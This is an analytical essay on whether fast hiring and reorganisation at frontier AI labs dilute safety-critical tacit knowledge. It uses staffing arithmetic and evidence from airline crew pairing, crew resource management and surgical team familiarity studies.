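# Does rapid staff growth at frontier AI labs erode safety-critical tacit knowledge?

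## Tacit knowledge and how growth, departures and reorganisation can dilute it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot fully put into words. Every skilled workplace relies partly on it. Some of it is safety-critical, meaning that its absence can lead to serious harm. Frontier AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models, have hired fast, reorganised often and begun to hand some of their checking to AI. This raises the question of whether they are losing such know-how. No published study appears to measure this loss inside a lab, so the evidence has to come from other fields, from what labs publish about themselves and from simple arithmetic.

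An example of tacit knowledge in model training comes from Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). Engineers at the company, which trains and hosts open AI models, had just replaced the software that feeds text to a model during training. Afterwards the training loss, a running measure of the model's prediction error, looked noisier. The difference "rang a bell" because a few years earlier the team had found a bug in code that shuffled whole documents but left the sequences inside a batch in order. They checked the new software and found it read each document straight through, so one long, low-quality file could fill an entire batch. They then reshuffled the data, which took about an hour.

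This example is only an illustration, because Hugging Face is not a frontier lab and the bug threatened a model's quality, not anyone's safety. But the same judgement matters in safety testing. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, told 80,000 Hours in May 2024 that when more computing power fails to improve a model, "It's always hard to know if it's you messing up" or a real limit. He also described Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, where a low score is taken as a sign that the model is still far from dangerous. If somebody sets up such a test badly, the model scores low for the wrong reason and the result is falsely reassuring. Someone who has tested many models and has a feel for what this one ought to score is the most likely to doubt the result.

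### What could be written down and what resists writing

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the remark that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to explain how. Polanyi argued that people attend to a whole while relying on many particulars that they do not attend to, and that their performance falters if they switch their attention to the particulars. He thought this applied to recognition as well as bodily skills. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi thought the list was useless until the student had learnt to apply it at the bedside. Reading a loss curve is plausibly a similar skill. Polanyi accepted that analysis can identify some of the particulars, as motion studies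 do for athletes and workers, but he thought it was always incomplete because the learner must still find the knack of putting the pieces together.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, is more willing to say which knowledge can be made explicit. His interest began with a study of how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, published in 1974, and he came to separate three kinds of tacit knowledge:

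- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise what a colleague needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks that science could in principle spell it out.
- Collective tacit knowledge consists of standards that a person absorbs by living among the people who hold them. Collins sees no way, for now, to make it explicit.

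His example of the last is a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they can't judge how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable.

Bodily skill hardly matters in an AI lab, so the useful distinction is between relational and collective knowledge. The shuffling bug was relational, because one sentence in a manual would have recorded it and an automatic test could catch it. Deciding how strange a result must look before somebody halts an expensive run is closer to collective knowledge, like the baker's tolerance. Collins observes that all these kinds of knowledge feel alike to a person who lacks them, since the way to get any of them is to spend time with someone who has it. A lab may therefore not know how much of its unwritten knowledge it could have written down.

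*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a program that checks the loss of the team's largest training run every 30 minutes. If ten steps in a row all exceed 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2, the program restarts training from a saved checkpoint. This is an example of codification, which means turning know-how into written procedures, checklists, tests or software. The thresholds suit the loss range of one run, and somebody has to reset them if that range shifts. The team deliberately let the program restart repeatedly from the same point, so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer to decide how far back to go. At one stage the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and it got past the problem only after returning to step 200,000.

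### Experience, familiarity and knowing whom to ask

A count of experienced staff misses some of what an organisation can lose. Individual experience is what one person has learned, and it goes wherever that person goes. Team familiarity is how much the members of a team have worked with one another before, however experienced each of them is. *Breaking the Familiarity Bias* (2025), a study of team formation in virtual reality, *Breaking the Familiarity Bias* 

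being its main title, cites earlier work that links familiarity to better performance. It also points to a cost: established members often see newcomers as less capable, which narrows the range of views a team considers.

Transactive memory is a group's shared sense of who knows what. It lets members draw on one another's expertise without knowing the details themselves. Wegner, Erber and Raymond compared it to a set of computers with separate memories, each holding a short directory of what the others store.

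People can lose any one of these and keep the rest. Argote and Ren (2012), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, imagine a market-research team in which one member writes the questions, another handles sampling and data analysis, and a third deals with clients. If the question writer moves to a new team, she keeps her skill, but her new colleagues may assume that she handles sampling too. A team can also stay together after a specialist leaves, in which case its members still know each other but their directory of who knows what is out of date. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (Robillard et al., 2022), which draws on interviews with 27 practitioners and managers at three companies, reports that a developer's temporary absence had the same impact as a permanent departure, because nobody could reach the expert when an urgent problem arose. A stable team can also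 lose individual skill if a machine takes over part of the work and its members stop practising.

A staff directory repairs only some of this. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, argue that transactive memory requires more than knowing "who knows what". Members must also hold different knowledge, have working habits for storing and retrieving it, and keep updating their picture of one another as they work. They cite a 2007 laboratory study by Lewis and colleagues, in which groups that had swapped a member tended to keep using an outdated picture.

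### How growth and exits change the mix of staff

*Team formation and team performance* (2022) points out that turnover, in which people leave and others replace them, changes both how knowledge is distributed in a team and the relations among its members. Growth adds newcomers even when nobody leaves.

Suppose that a lab starts the year with N people, grows by a fraction g, and loses a fraction q of its starting staff. It ends the year with N(1 + g) people. To get there it must hire gN people to grow and another qN to replace the leavers. If no newcomer leaves within the year, the newcomer share, meaning the fraction of staff who joined during the year, is

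(g + q) / (1 + g).

If a lab doubles in size over a year while 10% of its starting staff leave, 55% of its staff at the end of the year are newcomers (1.1 / 2). The other 45% have been there for at least a year.

Much checking takes two people, one to do the work and one to review it. If a share s of staff are veterans, the chance that two people chosen at random are both veterans is about s squared.

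| Growth in the year | Exits (share of starting staff) | Newcomer share | Veteran share | Random pairs with two veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| 100% | 10% | 55% | 45% | 20% |
| 200% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 9% |
| 0% | 55% | 55% | 45% | 20% |

As a lab grows, the share of pairs made up of two veterans falls much faster than the share of staff who are veterans. In a lab that has grown from 100 people to 200, with 90 veterans and 110 newcomers, about 30% of random pairs contain no veteran. Managers do not assign reviewers at random, so this lab could give almost every newcomer a veteran reviewer if the veterans have the time. A lab that has tripled has more than two newcomers for each veteran, so its veterans run out of time sooner.

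The lab in the last row of the table has the same newcomer share as the lab that doubled, but it has lost far more of its original staff. The doubling lab still employs 90 of its original 100 people in a workforce twice the size, so most of the knowledge remains but is harder to reach. The lab with 55% exits employs 45 of its original 100, so more than half of the people who held the knowledge have gone. The newcomer share doesn't capture this difference, or the difference between a recruit with ten years at a rival lab and a new graduate. The experienced recruit brings individual experience but doesn't yet know the new team or whom to ask.

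### How a reorganisation breaks up teams when nobody leaves

A reorganisation changes who works with whom or who reports to whom. It can remove most of the familiarity between colleagues in a company, even though it leaves each person's experience unchanged and, if there are no hires, the newcomer share at zero.

In a hypothetical lab, 100 people work in ten teams of ten and have worked only with their own teammates. If managers reshuffle everyone at random, each person's nine former teammates are spread among the 99 others, so any given new teammate has a 9 in 99 chance, or about 9%, of being a former one. The new teams contain 450 pairs of teammates, of which on average only about 41 have worked together before, compared with all 450 pairs in the old teams.

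Random reshuffling is an extreme case. If a whole team moves to a new manager, its members still work together, so their daily work changes little despite the large change to the organisation chart. Familiarity depends on how many working pairs a reorganisation splits, which companies seldom publish. Growth makes a random reshuffle more disruptive. If the same group of 100 loses ten people, gains 110 newcomers and is then randomly reshuffled, only about 2% of the new teammate pairs have worked together before.

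### The claim in four steps

The claim that rapid staff growth makes AI labs less safe has four steps, and it needs all of them:

1. Safety at AI labs depends on tacit knowledge.
2. Growth, departures and reshuffling dilute that knowledge.
3. The dilution raises errors.
4. Procedures and automation do not make up for it.

Accounts by people who train and test models, and postmortems, which explain what went wrong in an incident and why, can provide evidence for or against the idea that safety depends on tacit knowledge. Later in the same project, Hugging Face met a worse bug that left the loss curve looking normal. The team noticed it after about a trillion tokens of training, when they compared the model's test scores with those of saved checkpoints from an earlier, smaller model and found that the larger one was doing worse. Good records allowed the team to catch a bug that an experienced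 person looking at the curve would have missed, although somebody still had to judge that the gap was suspicious and guess where to look. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) states that every frontier organisation loses significant operational understanding through turnover among technical leaders, but it doesn't measure this loss.

The formulas above use headcounts, joining dates and records of reorganisations to calculate shares of staff and of pairs. These shares only partly show whether knowledge has been diluted, because they don't measure how much knowledge newcomers still lack after three or six months. That depends on how well the veterans teach them.

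Testing whether dilution leads to errors requires comparing groups that do similar work but differ in how long their members have been there or worked together. Such comparisons exist for aviation, surgery, laboratory experiments and software projects, but work in an AI lab may be too different for their findings to apply. Published accounts of errors at AI labs can show how a particular loss of knowledge led to a mistake, but without a count of the mistakes that stable teams make, they cannot show whether such losses make mistakes more frequent.

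There is already reason for optimism about procedures and automation. Argote and Ren observe that routines depend less on particular people than transactive memory does, and that organisations that rely on routines suffer less from turnover. The restart program in *K2-Horizon*, for example, would keep working if the person who wrote it resigned, at least until the loss range shifted.

Busy people write little down. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), an interview study at a national space research centre, six of ten participants described a loss of knowledge about past failures as developers came and went. An engineer quoted in the study said that senior colleagues lacked the time to record what they knew. Even recorded lessons were scattered and hard to find. *Hivemind* (2026) likewise attributes much unshared knowledge to lack of time, and proposes an AI system that would bring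 existing knowledge to colleagues who need it and credit its source.

Such a system can pass on only what it can capture. *Academia x Industry* (2026), on chip design, argues that better models will never recover expertise that nobody recorded in a form AI can use. That is probably too strong for knowledge that leaves traces, since researchers already use AI to reconstruct a program's architecture from its code. The claim is more convincing for the reasons behind a decision, which *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) says are mostly in people's heads. That article also cites Ford, which found that it had lost critical knowledge by replacing people with AI and is now trying to rehire senior engineers.

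## Airline crews on their first flights together

Airlines routinely pair pilots who have never met, and government investigators examine the flights that go badly wrong, so aviation is a good place to look for an effect of team familiarity on safety. The captain commands the flight and the first officer is second in command, but the two usually take turns at the controls. While one flies, the other watches the instruments, reads out checklists and points out mistakes. This is a fast form of human checking, in which one person reviews another's work or decisions before they take effect.

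The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looked for patterns across 37 accidents in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). These were all the accidents to larger US airliners between 1978 and 1990 that the NTSB had investigated in depth and attributed at least partly to the crew. The files showed how long the two pilots had been flying together in fewer than half of the cases. Among those, 11 of 15 accidents (73%) happened on the pair's first day together, and 7 of 16 (44%) on their first flight.

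### How often pilots are new to each other

Those percentages are alarming only if new pairs are rare on ordinary flights. To estimate how rare they are, the NTSB asked four airlines how long their crews stayed together on average in one randomly chosen month of 1993. If the average pairing lasts n flights, about 1/n of all flights are first flights. The agency's estimate was 2.8% at one major airline, where pairings lasted about 36 flights, and 10.5% at a small passenger airline, where they lasted fewer than ten. The share of days that were a crew's first together, estimated the same way, was 6.8% at the major airline and 30.3% at the small one.

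An odds ratio puts the accident figures and the base rates on one scale. If a is the share of accidents that happened on first flights, and b is the share of all flights that are first flights, the odds ratio is

(a / (1 − a)) / (b / (1 − b)).

The odds ratio equals the accident rate on first flights divided by the accident rate on all other flights. Seven accidents happened on first flights and nine on later ones, so the odds that an accident flight was a first flight were 7/9, or 0.78. At the small passenger airline, the odds that an ordinary flight was a first flight were 0.105/0.895, or 0.117. Dividing 0.78 by 0.117 gives an odds ratio of 6.6.

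| Airline supplying the base rate | First flights, share of all flights | Odds ratio | First days, share of all days | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major airline 1 | 2.8% | 27 | 6.8% | 38 |
| Major airline 2 | 3.9% | 19 | not available | – |
| Small passenger airline | 10.5% | 6.6 | 30.3% | 6.3 |
| Small cargo airline | 7.1% | 10 | not available | – |

The estimates range from about 6 to almost 40, depending on which airline is used to represent normal practice. The lower estimates are probably more accurate, because many of the 37 accidents happened to small operators such as Pilgrim Airlines and Air Illinois, whose schedules may well have resembled the small passenger airline's. The base rates also come from a single month, more than two years after the last accident in the study.

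The missing records are a bigger worry. Investigators may have been more likely to record that two pilots had just met than that they had flown together for weeks. In the most extreme case, where none of the accidents with missing data involved a new pair, first flights would account for 7 of 37 accidents. The odds ratio would then fall to 2 using the small passenger airline's base rate and 8 using the first major airline's. First days would account for 11 of 37 accidents, or 30%, almost exactly what the small passenger airline's schedule would produce by chance.

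The small sample also makes the estimate uncertain, with a standard 95% confidence interval around 7 in 16 running from about 20% to 70%. Even 20% is roughly twice the highest base rate for first flights, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But a real effect much smaller than the table implies would fit the evidence.

### New pairs or new first officers

A first flight together may also be risky because one of the pilots is new to the job. Of the 32 first officers whose time in the position was on file, 17 were in their first year as a first officer at that airline. The first officers in the study had a median of 5,110 total flight hours, but only 419 hours as first officer in the type of aircraft that crashed. New first officers have also flown with few of the airline's captains, so an accident that seems to result from the crew's unfamiliarity with each other could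 instead result from the first officer's inexperience.

The NTSB suggested that "rapid growth and turnover" might explain why so many of these first officers were inexperienced. When an airline expands quickly, its first officers soon move to another aircraft type or become captains, and newer pilots replace them. The agency also suggested a different explanation, that the first year is a critical period for a first officer's performance.

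To check whether the first officers in the accidents were unusual, the agency collected the hours of 1,649 first officers who were flying for four airlines on a randomly chosen day in 1993. The accident group had less experience than first officers at one major airline, but about the same as those at the other major airline and at a small cargo airline. The agency attributed the differences among the airlines to hiring, expansion and the mix of aircraft, and drew no conclusion. Its comparison therefore could not confirm that growth contributed to these accidents, though that is a reasonable guess.

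It had more success ruling out the possibility that first flights looked dangerous only because captains were flying them. Captains often choose to fly on their first trip with a new first officer, and they were at the controls in 30 of the 37 accidents. But among the accidents with usable records, 5 of the 12 flown by captains were first flights, compared with 2 of the 3 flown by first officers.

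### The simulator study that set out to measure fatigue

A NASA experiment gives better evidence that familiarity itself matters, although it was a study of tiredness. In *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986), 20 volunteer airline crews flew a realistic trip in a simulator. Half flew it two to three hours after finishing three days of busy short-haul work, and the other half flew it after at least three days off.

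Michael Schrage's book *Serious Play*, in a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, describes a scenario that began as a routine trip. Bad weather forced the crew to abandon a landing, and then a hydraulic system failed. The two pilots had to choose another airport and extend the landing gear and flaps manually while flying the approach faster than normal.

The crews who had just come off duty were significantly more tired, as expected. Yet an expert observer rated them significantly better on several aspects of performance relevant to safety, and they talked to each other significantly more. According to Schrage, they also made fewer serious errors. The researchers then realised that most of the tired crews had just flown together for three days, while most of the rested crews had no recent experience of each other. When they reanalysed the results, whether two pilots had recently flown together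 mattered far more than whether they were tired.

The airlines' rosters, not random assignment, determined which pilots knew each other. Those who did had also spent the previous three days flying, so they may have been sharper for reasons unrelated to their partner. With 20 crews, and familiarity so closely tied to the duty schedule, a second analysis could do little to separate the effect of familiarity from that of recent flying. A cleaner experiment would give every pilot three days of flying and then put half of them in the simulator with a new partner. Still, three days off is a short break for a professional pilot and seems unlikely to explain why rested pilots did worse than tired ones. The extra talking is also what one would expect from two people used to working together.

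Schrage adds that three of the worst accidents of the period involved newly paired crews: a stall in icy conditions, an aborted takeoff that ended in the water and a runway collision in fog. These cases show that the problem can arise in real flights, but three accidents picked for their severity can't show how often it does.

If the NASA result is right, pilots gain much of the benefit of familiarity within three days. At the first major airline in the NTSB's survey, crews flew about 2.4 flights a day, so a pair would complete about seven flights in that time, each with its own takeoff and landing. At an AI lab, a large training run or a round of safety testing can take weeks. If familiarity grows with the number of tasks people finish together, new colleagues on a reshuffled team might need many months to reach the same point.

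### A later study with a weaker result

In *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues examined 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010. Of the 46 with data, 25 (54%) happened on the first day of the two pilots' current trip together. Of the 24 with data on earlier trips, 11 (46%) involved pilots who had never been paired before. They conclude that low familiarity may raise accident rates, but they give no figures for ordinary flights, so these percentages alone cannot support that conclusion.

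Unlike the NTSB, Boss and colleagues included accidents in which investigators had not faulted the pilots, such as those with purely mechanical causes. These accidents are a rough substitute for ordinary flights, because a part should be about as likely to fail on an established pair's flight as on a new pair's. If unfamiliarity leads to crew errors, new pairs should be more common in the accidents for which investigators faulted the pilots. But the share of first-day crews was almost identical in the two groups (p = 0.92), and the share of first-time pairings did not differ significantly (p = 0.48).

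Taken at face value, this means that about half of ordinary flights in the period were on the first day of a trip. Against a base rate of 54%, the NTSB's 11 accidents in 15 would give an odds ratio of only 2.3. But the comparison is weak, because only 16 of the 50 accidents involved pilots whom investigators had not faulted, and the first day of a trip is not the same as the first day that two people fly together. Pilots who are new to each other might also cope less well with a broken part without doing anything that investigators would criticise. The later data are a good reason to distrust the larger odds ratios, but they do not refute the NTSB's finding.

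The accident data also offer little support for the theory about new first officers. Of 49 first officers, 13 had been at the airline for less than a year, and these newcomers were not significantly more common in accidents where investigators faulted the pilots.

### How strangers fly safely

The obvious objection is that large airlines pair strangers every day and are extremely safe. Their size makes such pairings hard to avoid. The NTSB's one-day sample included 1,073 first officers at a single major airline. Even if only a quarter of them flew a captain's type of aircraft, a captain who changed partners every month would need more than 20 years to fly with each of that quarter once.

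US airlines made more than 139 million departures between 1991 and 2010. Of the 50 major accidents in that period, 34 involved some fault by the pilots, or about one for every 4 million departures. If 10.5% of flights were a crew's first together, and these were 6.6 times as dangerous as the rest, the risk of such an accident would be about one in a million on a first flight and one in 6.5 million on any other. Unfamiliarity can multiply a risk several times and still leave it tiny if something else keeps the underlying risk low.

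Standard procedures help pilots who have never flown together, because each can predict what the other should do without knowing anything about the person. Becker and Ayton describe the framework in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (2024). One pilot is legally in command. In a separate division of roles, one is the "pilot flying" and the other the "pilot monitoring", each with set duties. All professional pilots must also show the same set of competencies to gain a licence, and again every year to keep it.

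Procedures also specify when the monitoring pilot should speak, so a first officer who has just met the captain can apply them as well as an old colleague can. At one airline in the NTSB study, the monitoring pilot had to call out if the aircraft was less than 500 feet above the airfield and flying 10 knots faster than intended. Most airlines also set heights at which the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and configuration must be within stated limits. If they are not, the crew should abandon the landing and try again.

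The accidents show that such rules help less with tactical decisions than with procedures. The NTSB identified 302 errors in the 37 accidents. Of these, 70 errors, spread across 31 accidents, were failures by one pilot to notice or challenge another's mistake. Such failures followed 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as a skipped checklist or a missing callout, and 28 of the 51 errors in tactical decisions, such as carrying on with a bad approach. Investigators could not always tell whether a pilot had challenged a mistake, so the true proportions are uncertain, but the gap is large. A first officer can point out a missed checklist without much argument, but questioning a captain's decision to keep descending means judging that the captain is wrong, choosing when to say so and risking offence.

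This distinction applies fairly directly to AI labs. The restart program in *K2-Horizon*, with its fixed loss thresholds, resembles the airspeed callout. Telling a senior researcher that a safety test looks badly set up is closer to challenging the captain's approach. Unfamiliar colleagues are likely to find that harder, and there is no fixed threshold to trigger it.

### Training people to challenge each other

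Airlines try to cover this gap with crew resource management, training in communication, decision-making and the use of everyone's knowledge. Becker and Ayton trace it to NASA research in the late 1970s, which found that failures of leadership and coordination had contributed to several jet accidents. In a well-known example, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people. Investigators found that one of the captains had suppressed his crew's concerns. The early courses tried to make junior pilots more assertive and captains less authoritarian. The training became mandatory for all pilots in 1995.

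A full programme has three parts, according to US guidance that the NTSB endorsed. Pilots first learn the ideas in a classroom. They then practise as a complete crew in a simulator and watch recordings of themselves. Finally, instructors and managers reinforce the habits during normal flying. Repetition matters because research by NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, found that pilots' attitudes tend to slip back after a single course. The NTSB thought simulator practice might be especially helpful to crews who did not know each other. It also proposed that the flying pilot should sometimes make a deliberate mistake, so that the other pilot had a real one to catch.

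It is harder to establish whether the training works, because major accidents are so rare that no single airline's record could show this within a few years. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990) noted in *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?* that people had been asking the question since 1979. Becker and Ayton analysed 841 accidents and serious incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020, long after the training became standard. They found significantly more of them when the captain was flying and the co-pilot monitoring than when the roles were reversed. Since pilots share the flying about equally, they conclude that the training has failed to prevent poor teamwork.

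That conclusion goes a little too far. An imbalance between captains and co-pilots shows that rank still hinders checking, but the training could have reduced accidents of both kinds and left the imbalance in place. The study also did not examine how well the pilots knew each other. It does suggest that four decades of effort have not made co-pilots' challenges to captains reliable, even in an industry with clear roles and regular practice. AI labs have no common licence or shared manual of this kind, so colleagues who are new to each other have less to rely on.

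Growth also makes the timing of training important. In the early 1990s, many airlines gave simulator practice in teamwork only at annual refresher sessions. More than half of the first officers in the NTSB study were in their first year in the job, so a session at the end of that year would have come too late. In a survey by the pilots' union, four of the eight larger airlines that replied hired people directly as first officers, and two of those gave new hires no full-crew simulator training. The NTSB asked the regulator to require pilots to practise challenging each other's errors in a simulator whenever they qualify for a new position, including their first.

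## Surgical teams that have and have not worked together

Surgeons, like airline captains, often work with people they barely know. Major complications are far more common after surgery than accidents are in aviation, so researchers can study hundreds of thousands of operations instead of a few dozen crashes. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Surgery*, Julie Hallet, a cancer surgeon in Toronto, and her colleagues examined 711,005 high-risk planned operations in Ontario between 2009 and 2019 (Zou, 2025, *Surgical teams with more experience working together associated with fewer patient complications*).

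Hallet said on the podcast *Scalpel and Sword*, in the episode *Surgical Synergy*, that the idea grew out of frustration at work. Only ten hospitals in Ontario may do her kind of liver and pancreas surgery, and their surgeons must keep up a high number of operations. Anaesthesiologists had no such requirement. Her department had about 50, and she might work with a different one every day she operated.

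The researchers measured how familiar each surgeon and anaesthesiologist were with each other by counting the operations of the same type they had done together per year over the previous four years (Danford, 2025, *Study: Surgeon-anesthesiologist familiarity could reduce complications in select surgeries*). They looked for major complications within 90 days, meaning those that required a further procedure, threatened the patient's life or caused death (grades 3 to 5 on the standard Clavien-Dindo scale).

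Busy surgeons and hospitals tend to get better results anyway, so the researchers adjusted for the number of operations that the hospital, surgeon and anaesthesiologist each did, as Becker's ASC noted in *Surgeon, anesthesiologist bond makes surgeries safer*. They also adjusted for the type of hospital and for the patient's age, sex and other illnesses. After these adjustments, patients of more familiar pairs had fewer major complications in four of the eleven kinds of surgery.

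| Kind of surgery | Odds ratio for a major complication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk gastrointestinal | 0.92 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Low-risk gastrointestinal | 0.96 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Gynaecological cancer | 0.97 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Spine | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |

An odds ratio of 0.92 means that the odds of a major complication were 8% lower for each extra operation a year that the pair had done together. Since the measure covers four years, one extra operation a year is about four extra operations in all. The gain for any one patient is small. In spine surgery, 9.7% of patients had a major complication, which is odds of 0.107. Multiplying those odds by 0.97 gives 0.104, or a risk of 9.44%, so about one patient in 380 would avoid a major complication.

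Hallet and her colleagues found no significant association in heart, lung, head and neck, vascular, neurological, genitourinary or orthopaedic surgery. Hallet's explanation is that some of these teams are already stable. The average pair did nine heart operations or eight orthopaedic ones together each year, compared with three or fewer for most other kinds. This doesn't explain the results for several of the seven, including vascular and head and neck surgery, where pairs operated together as rarely as in the four kinds that showed a benefit. It also seems inconsistent with her remark on the podcast that the researchers searched hard for a number of shared operations beyond which the benefit stops, and found none. If there is no such number, heart teams should still benefit from their tenth operation together.

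Testing eleven kinds of surgery might produce one significant result by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain four, especially since all four point the same way. Hallet acknowledges that population records can't show why familiarity would help. She suspects transactive memory, greater trust, and more willingness to offer and accept help. The records also had no information on nurses.

### Familiarity or skill

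As with new first officers, an apparent effect of familiarity could be an effect of experience. The Ontario researchers adjusted for each doctor's number of operations, but two older studies focused mainly on distinguishing the two effects.

Reagans, Argote and Brooks (2005), in *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together*, studied joint replacements at a teaching hospital. They distinguished between individuals' experience with a task, the organisation's experience that staff can draw on, and the experience people gain by working together, which improves their coordination. Each kind of experience had a distinct effect when the other two were held constant. This suggests that two teams with equally practised members can perform differently because one has worked together longer. The researchers measured performance by how long the operation took, not by patient outcomes.

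In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) used patient deaths to measure heart surgeons' results. Some heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital, while the anaesthesiologists, nurses and technicians around them work for only one. Surgeons' results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations they had recently done there, but not with the number they had done elsewhere. If results depended only on the surgeon's skill, practice at one hospital should have helped patients at the other just as much.

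Each additional operation a surgeon did at a hospital lowered the death rate among their patients there by 0.018 percentage points, according to figures from the book *Economics 2.0* that the blog Healthcare Economist reports. An additional operation at another hospital in the same three months lowered that rate by only 0.001 points. Twenty extra operations would prevent about 3.6 deaths per 1,000 patients at the hospital where the surgeon did them, and about 0.2 per 1,000 at the other.

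What the surgeons were learning is less clear. In the abstract, which Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes, Huckman and Pisano offer "preliminary evidence" that the cause is familiarity with the hospital's "assets". These could include colleagues, but also equipment, the layout of the operating room or the habits of the intensive care unit. Doctors may also send more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where that surgeon already gets good results, in which case the good results would be causing the high patient numbers.

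If part of a heart surgeon's skill doesn't carry over to a new hospital, whatever the reason, part of a researcher's skill may not carry over to a new lab. An AI lab that grows by hiring experts from its rivals would then gain less than their years of experience suggest. The loss could be smaller for researchers than for surgeons, because researchers often use the same programming tools wherever they work, but it could also be larger, because labs keep many of their methods secret while hospitals do roughly the same heart operations.

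In *Do not break up the surgical team!*, Finnesgard, Pandian and colleagues (2018) reversed Huckman and Pisano's approach by keeping the surgeon the same and studying a change of assistant. They compared one surgeon's last 100 keyhole pancreas operations with a familiar assistant to the operations that followed with a replacement, and concluded that familiarity and expertise both affect operating time. This change resembles an experienced member leaving a team. But the surgeon lost the assistant's familiarity and expertise at the same time, so the comparison can't easily show which loss mattered more.

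### Strong evidence on speed, weaker evidence on harm

Surgical teams whose members have worked together before finish operations sooner. *A Systematic Review of Operative Team Familiarity on Metrics of Efficiency* (2022) covers 15 studies and 24,340 operations. On average, familiar teams' operations were shorter by 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 1.00). If the standard deviation is an hour, familiar teams finish about half an hour sooner, with an interval from about one minute to a full hour. Results for patients' outcomes were much less consistent across the studies.

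More recent work also finds that familiar teams save time. *Renal, bladder and prostate cancer surgery outcomes with respect to team familiarity* (Roberts, Cumberbatch and Catto, 2025) analysed 1,043 cancer operations in Sheffield and scored each seven-person team by how often each of its 21 possible pairs had worked together. After adjustment for the patient and the type of operation, each extra point on the score was associated with 1.88 fewer minutes. The average score was 14.2, with a standard deviation of 7.2, so a team one standard deviation above average would save about 14 minutes.

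Many researchers use operating time as their measure, partly because every operation has a duration and it is easy to record. But time is a poor guide to safety, particularly for AI labs. A reviewer who knows a colleague well may finish quickly because they understand each other, or because the reviewer trusts the colleague and checks less. Only a count of missed errors could distinguish these two explanations. The nearest equivalent in surgery is complications and deaths, and the evidence on those is more mixed than the evidence on time.

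*The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant* (Stelzl, Dey, Duclos and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,546 operations at four French university hospitals. When a surgeon and an assistant were new to each other, 23.0% of patients died, had a major surgical complication, needed an unplanned second operation or had an extended stay in intensive care. Over the pair's first 15 operations together, that share fell to 16.5%. Deaths alone fell from 2.3% to 1.4%, though that trend was not statistically significant. The researchers fitted a logarithmic curve, which is steepest at the start, so the idea that the first few operations matter most comes partly from their choice of curve.

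Studies of heart surgery disagree with one another:

- Awtry, Abernathy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Operative Team Familiarity on Cardiac Surgery Outcomes*, compared surgeon-anaesthesiologist pairs among 113,020 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Familiar pairs' patients had about 11% lower adjusted odds of dying within 30 days or having a complication. Without adjustment, 2.8% of them died within 30 days, compared with 3.1% for unfamiliar pairs.
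- Bauer, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Multicenter Analysis of the Relationship between Operative Team Familiarity and Safety*, examined 13,581 operations at three hospitals. Deaths and major complications were less common with the most familiar teams (16.0%) than with the least familiar (17.9%), but the association disappeared after adjustment for the patients' risks. Familiar teams did keep patients on the heart-lung machine for less time.
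- Lakha and colleagues studied 16,811 operations at a single centre. The least familiar fifth of pairs had 1.9 times the adjusted odds of a patient dying compared with the most familiar fifth, according to Beard (2026), in *Summary of "The Association Between Surgeon-Anesthesiologist Dyad Familiarity and Operative Mortality"*. The result held when the researchers accounted for each doctor's experience and when they left out the busiest surgeons.

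The studies may disagree partly because they define unfamiliar teams differently. In the Medicare study, the typical unfamiliar pair had not operated together in the previous six months. In the three-hospital study, some of the least familiar teams had members who had shared more than five operations, on average, within a year. If the first few operations bring most of the benefit, as the French curve implies, the three-hospital comparison would miss much of it. A simpler possible explanation is sample size, since the Medicare study had eight times as many patients and an 11% difference in odds is hard to detect in a smaller group.

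### Can training replace time together?

Hallet thinks that no protocol can reproduce what familiar teams have, and that people can get it only by working together more often. If she is right, the fourth step in the argument about AI labs, that procedures do not make up for lost knowledge, becomes more plausible. But her study compared pairs with more and less shared experience, and did not test whether a good protocol helps strangers. Airlines and structured patient handovers give some reason to think it can.

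Lentz, De Lind Van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2022) come closer to testing this in *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a review of 14 studies of "dedicated" teams. In most of these studies, though, the hospital had trained staff in teamwork, often with methods from airlines' crew resource management, rather than simply keeping the same people together. The results for operating time and complications were inconclusive. Deaths fell in the studies that counted them, but Lentz and colleagues judged the overall risk of bias to be high.

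Only one of the 14 studies was a randomised trial. It assigned 16 French hospitals to receive team training and 15 to carry on as usual. Major adverse events fell from 8.8% of patients to 5.5% in the trained hospitals, and from 7.9% to 5.4% in the others over the same period. The difference between the two groups was well within the range of chance. Several of the other studies had no comparison group, so any improvement they found could easily have been a general one rather than an effect of training.

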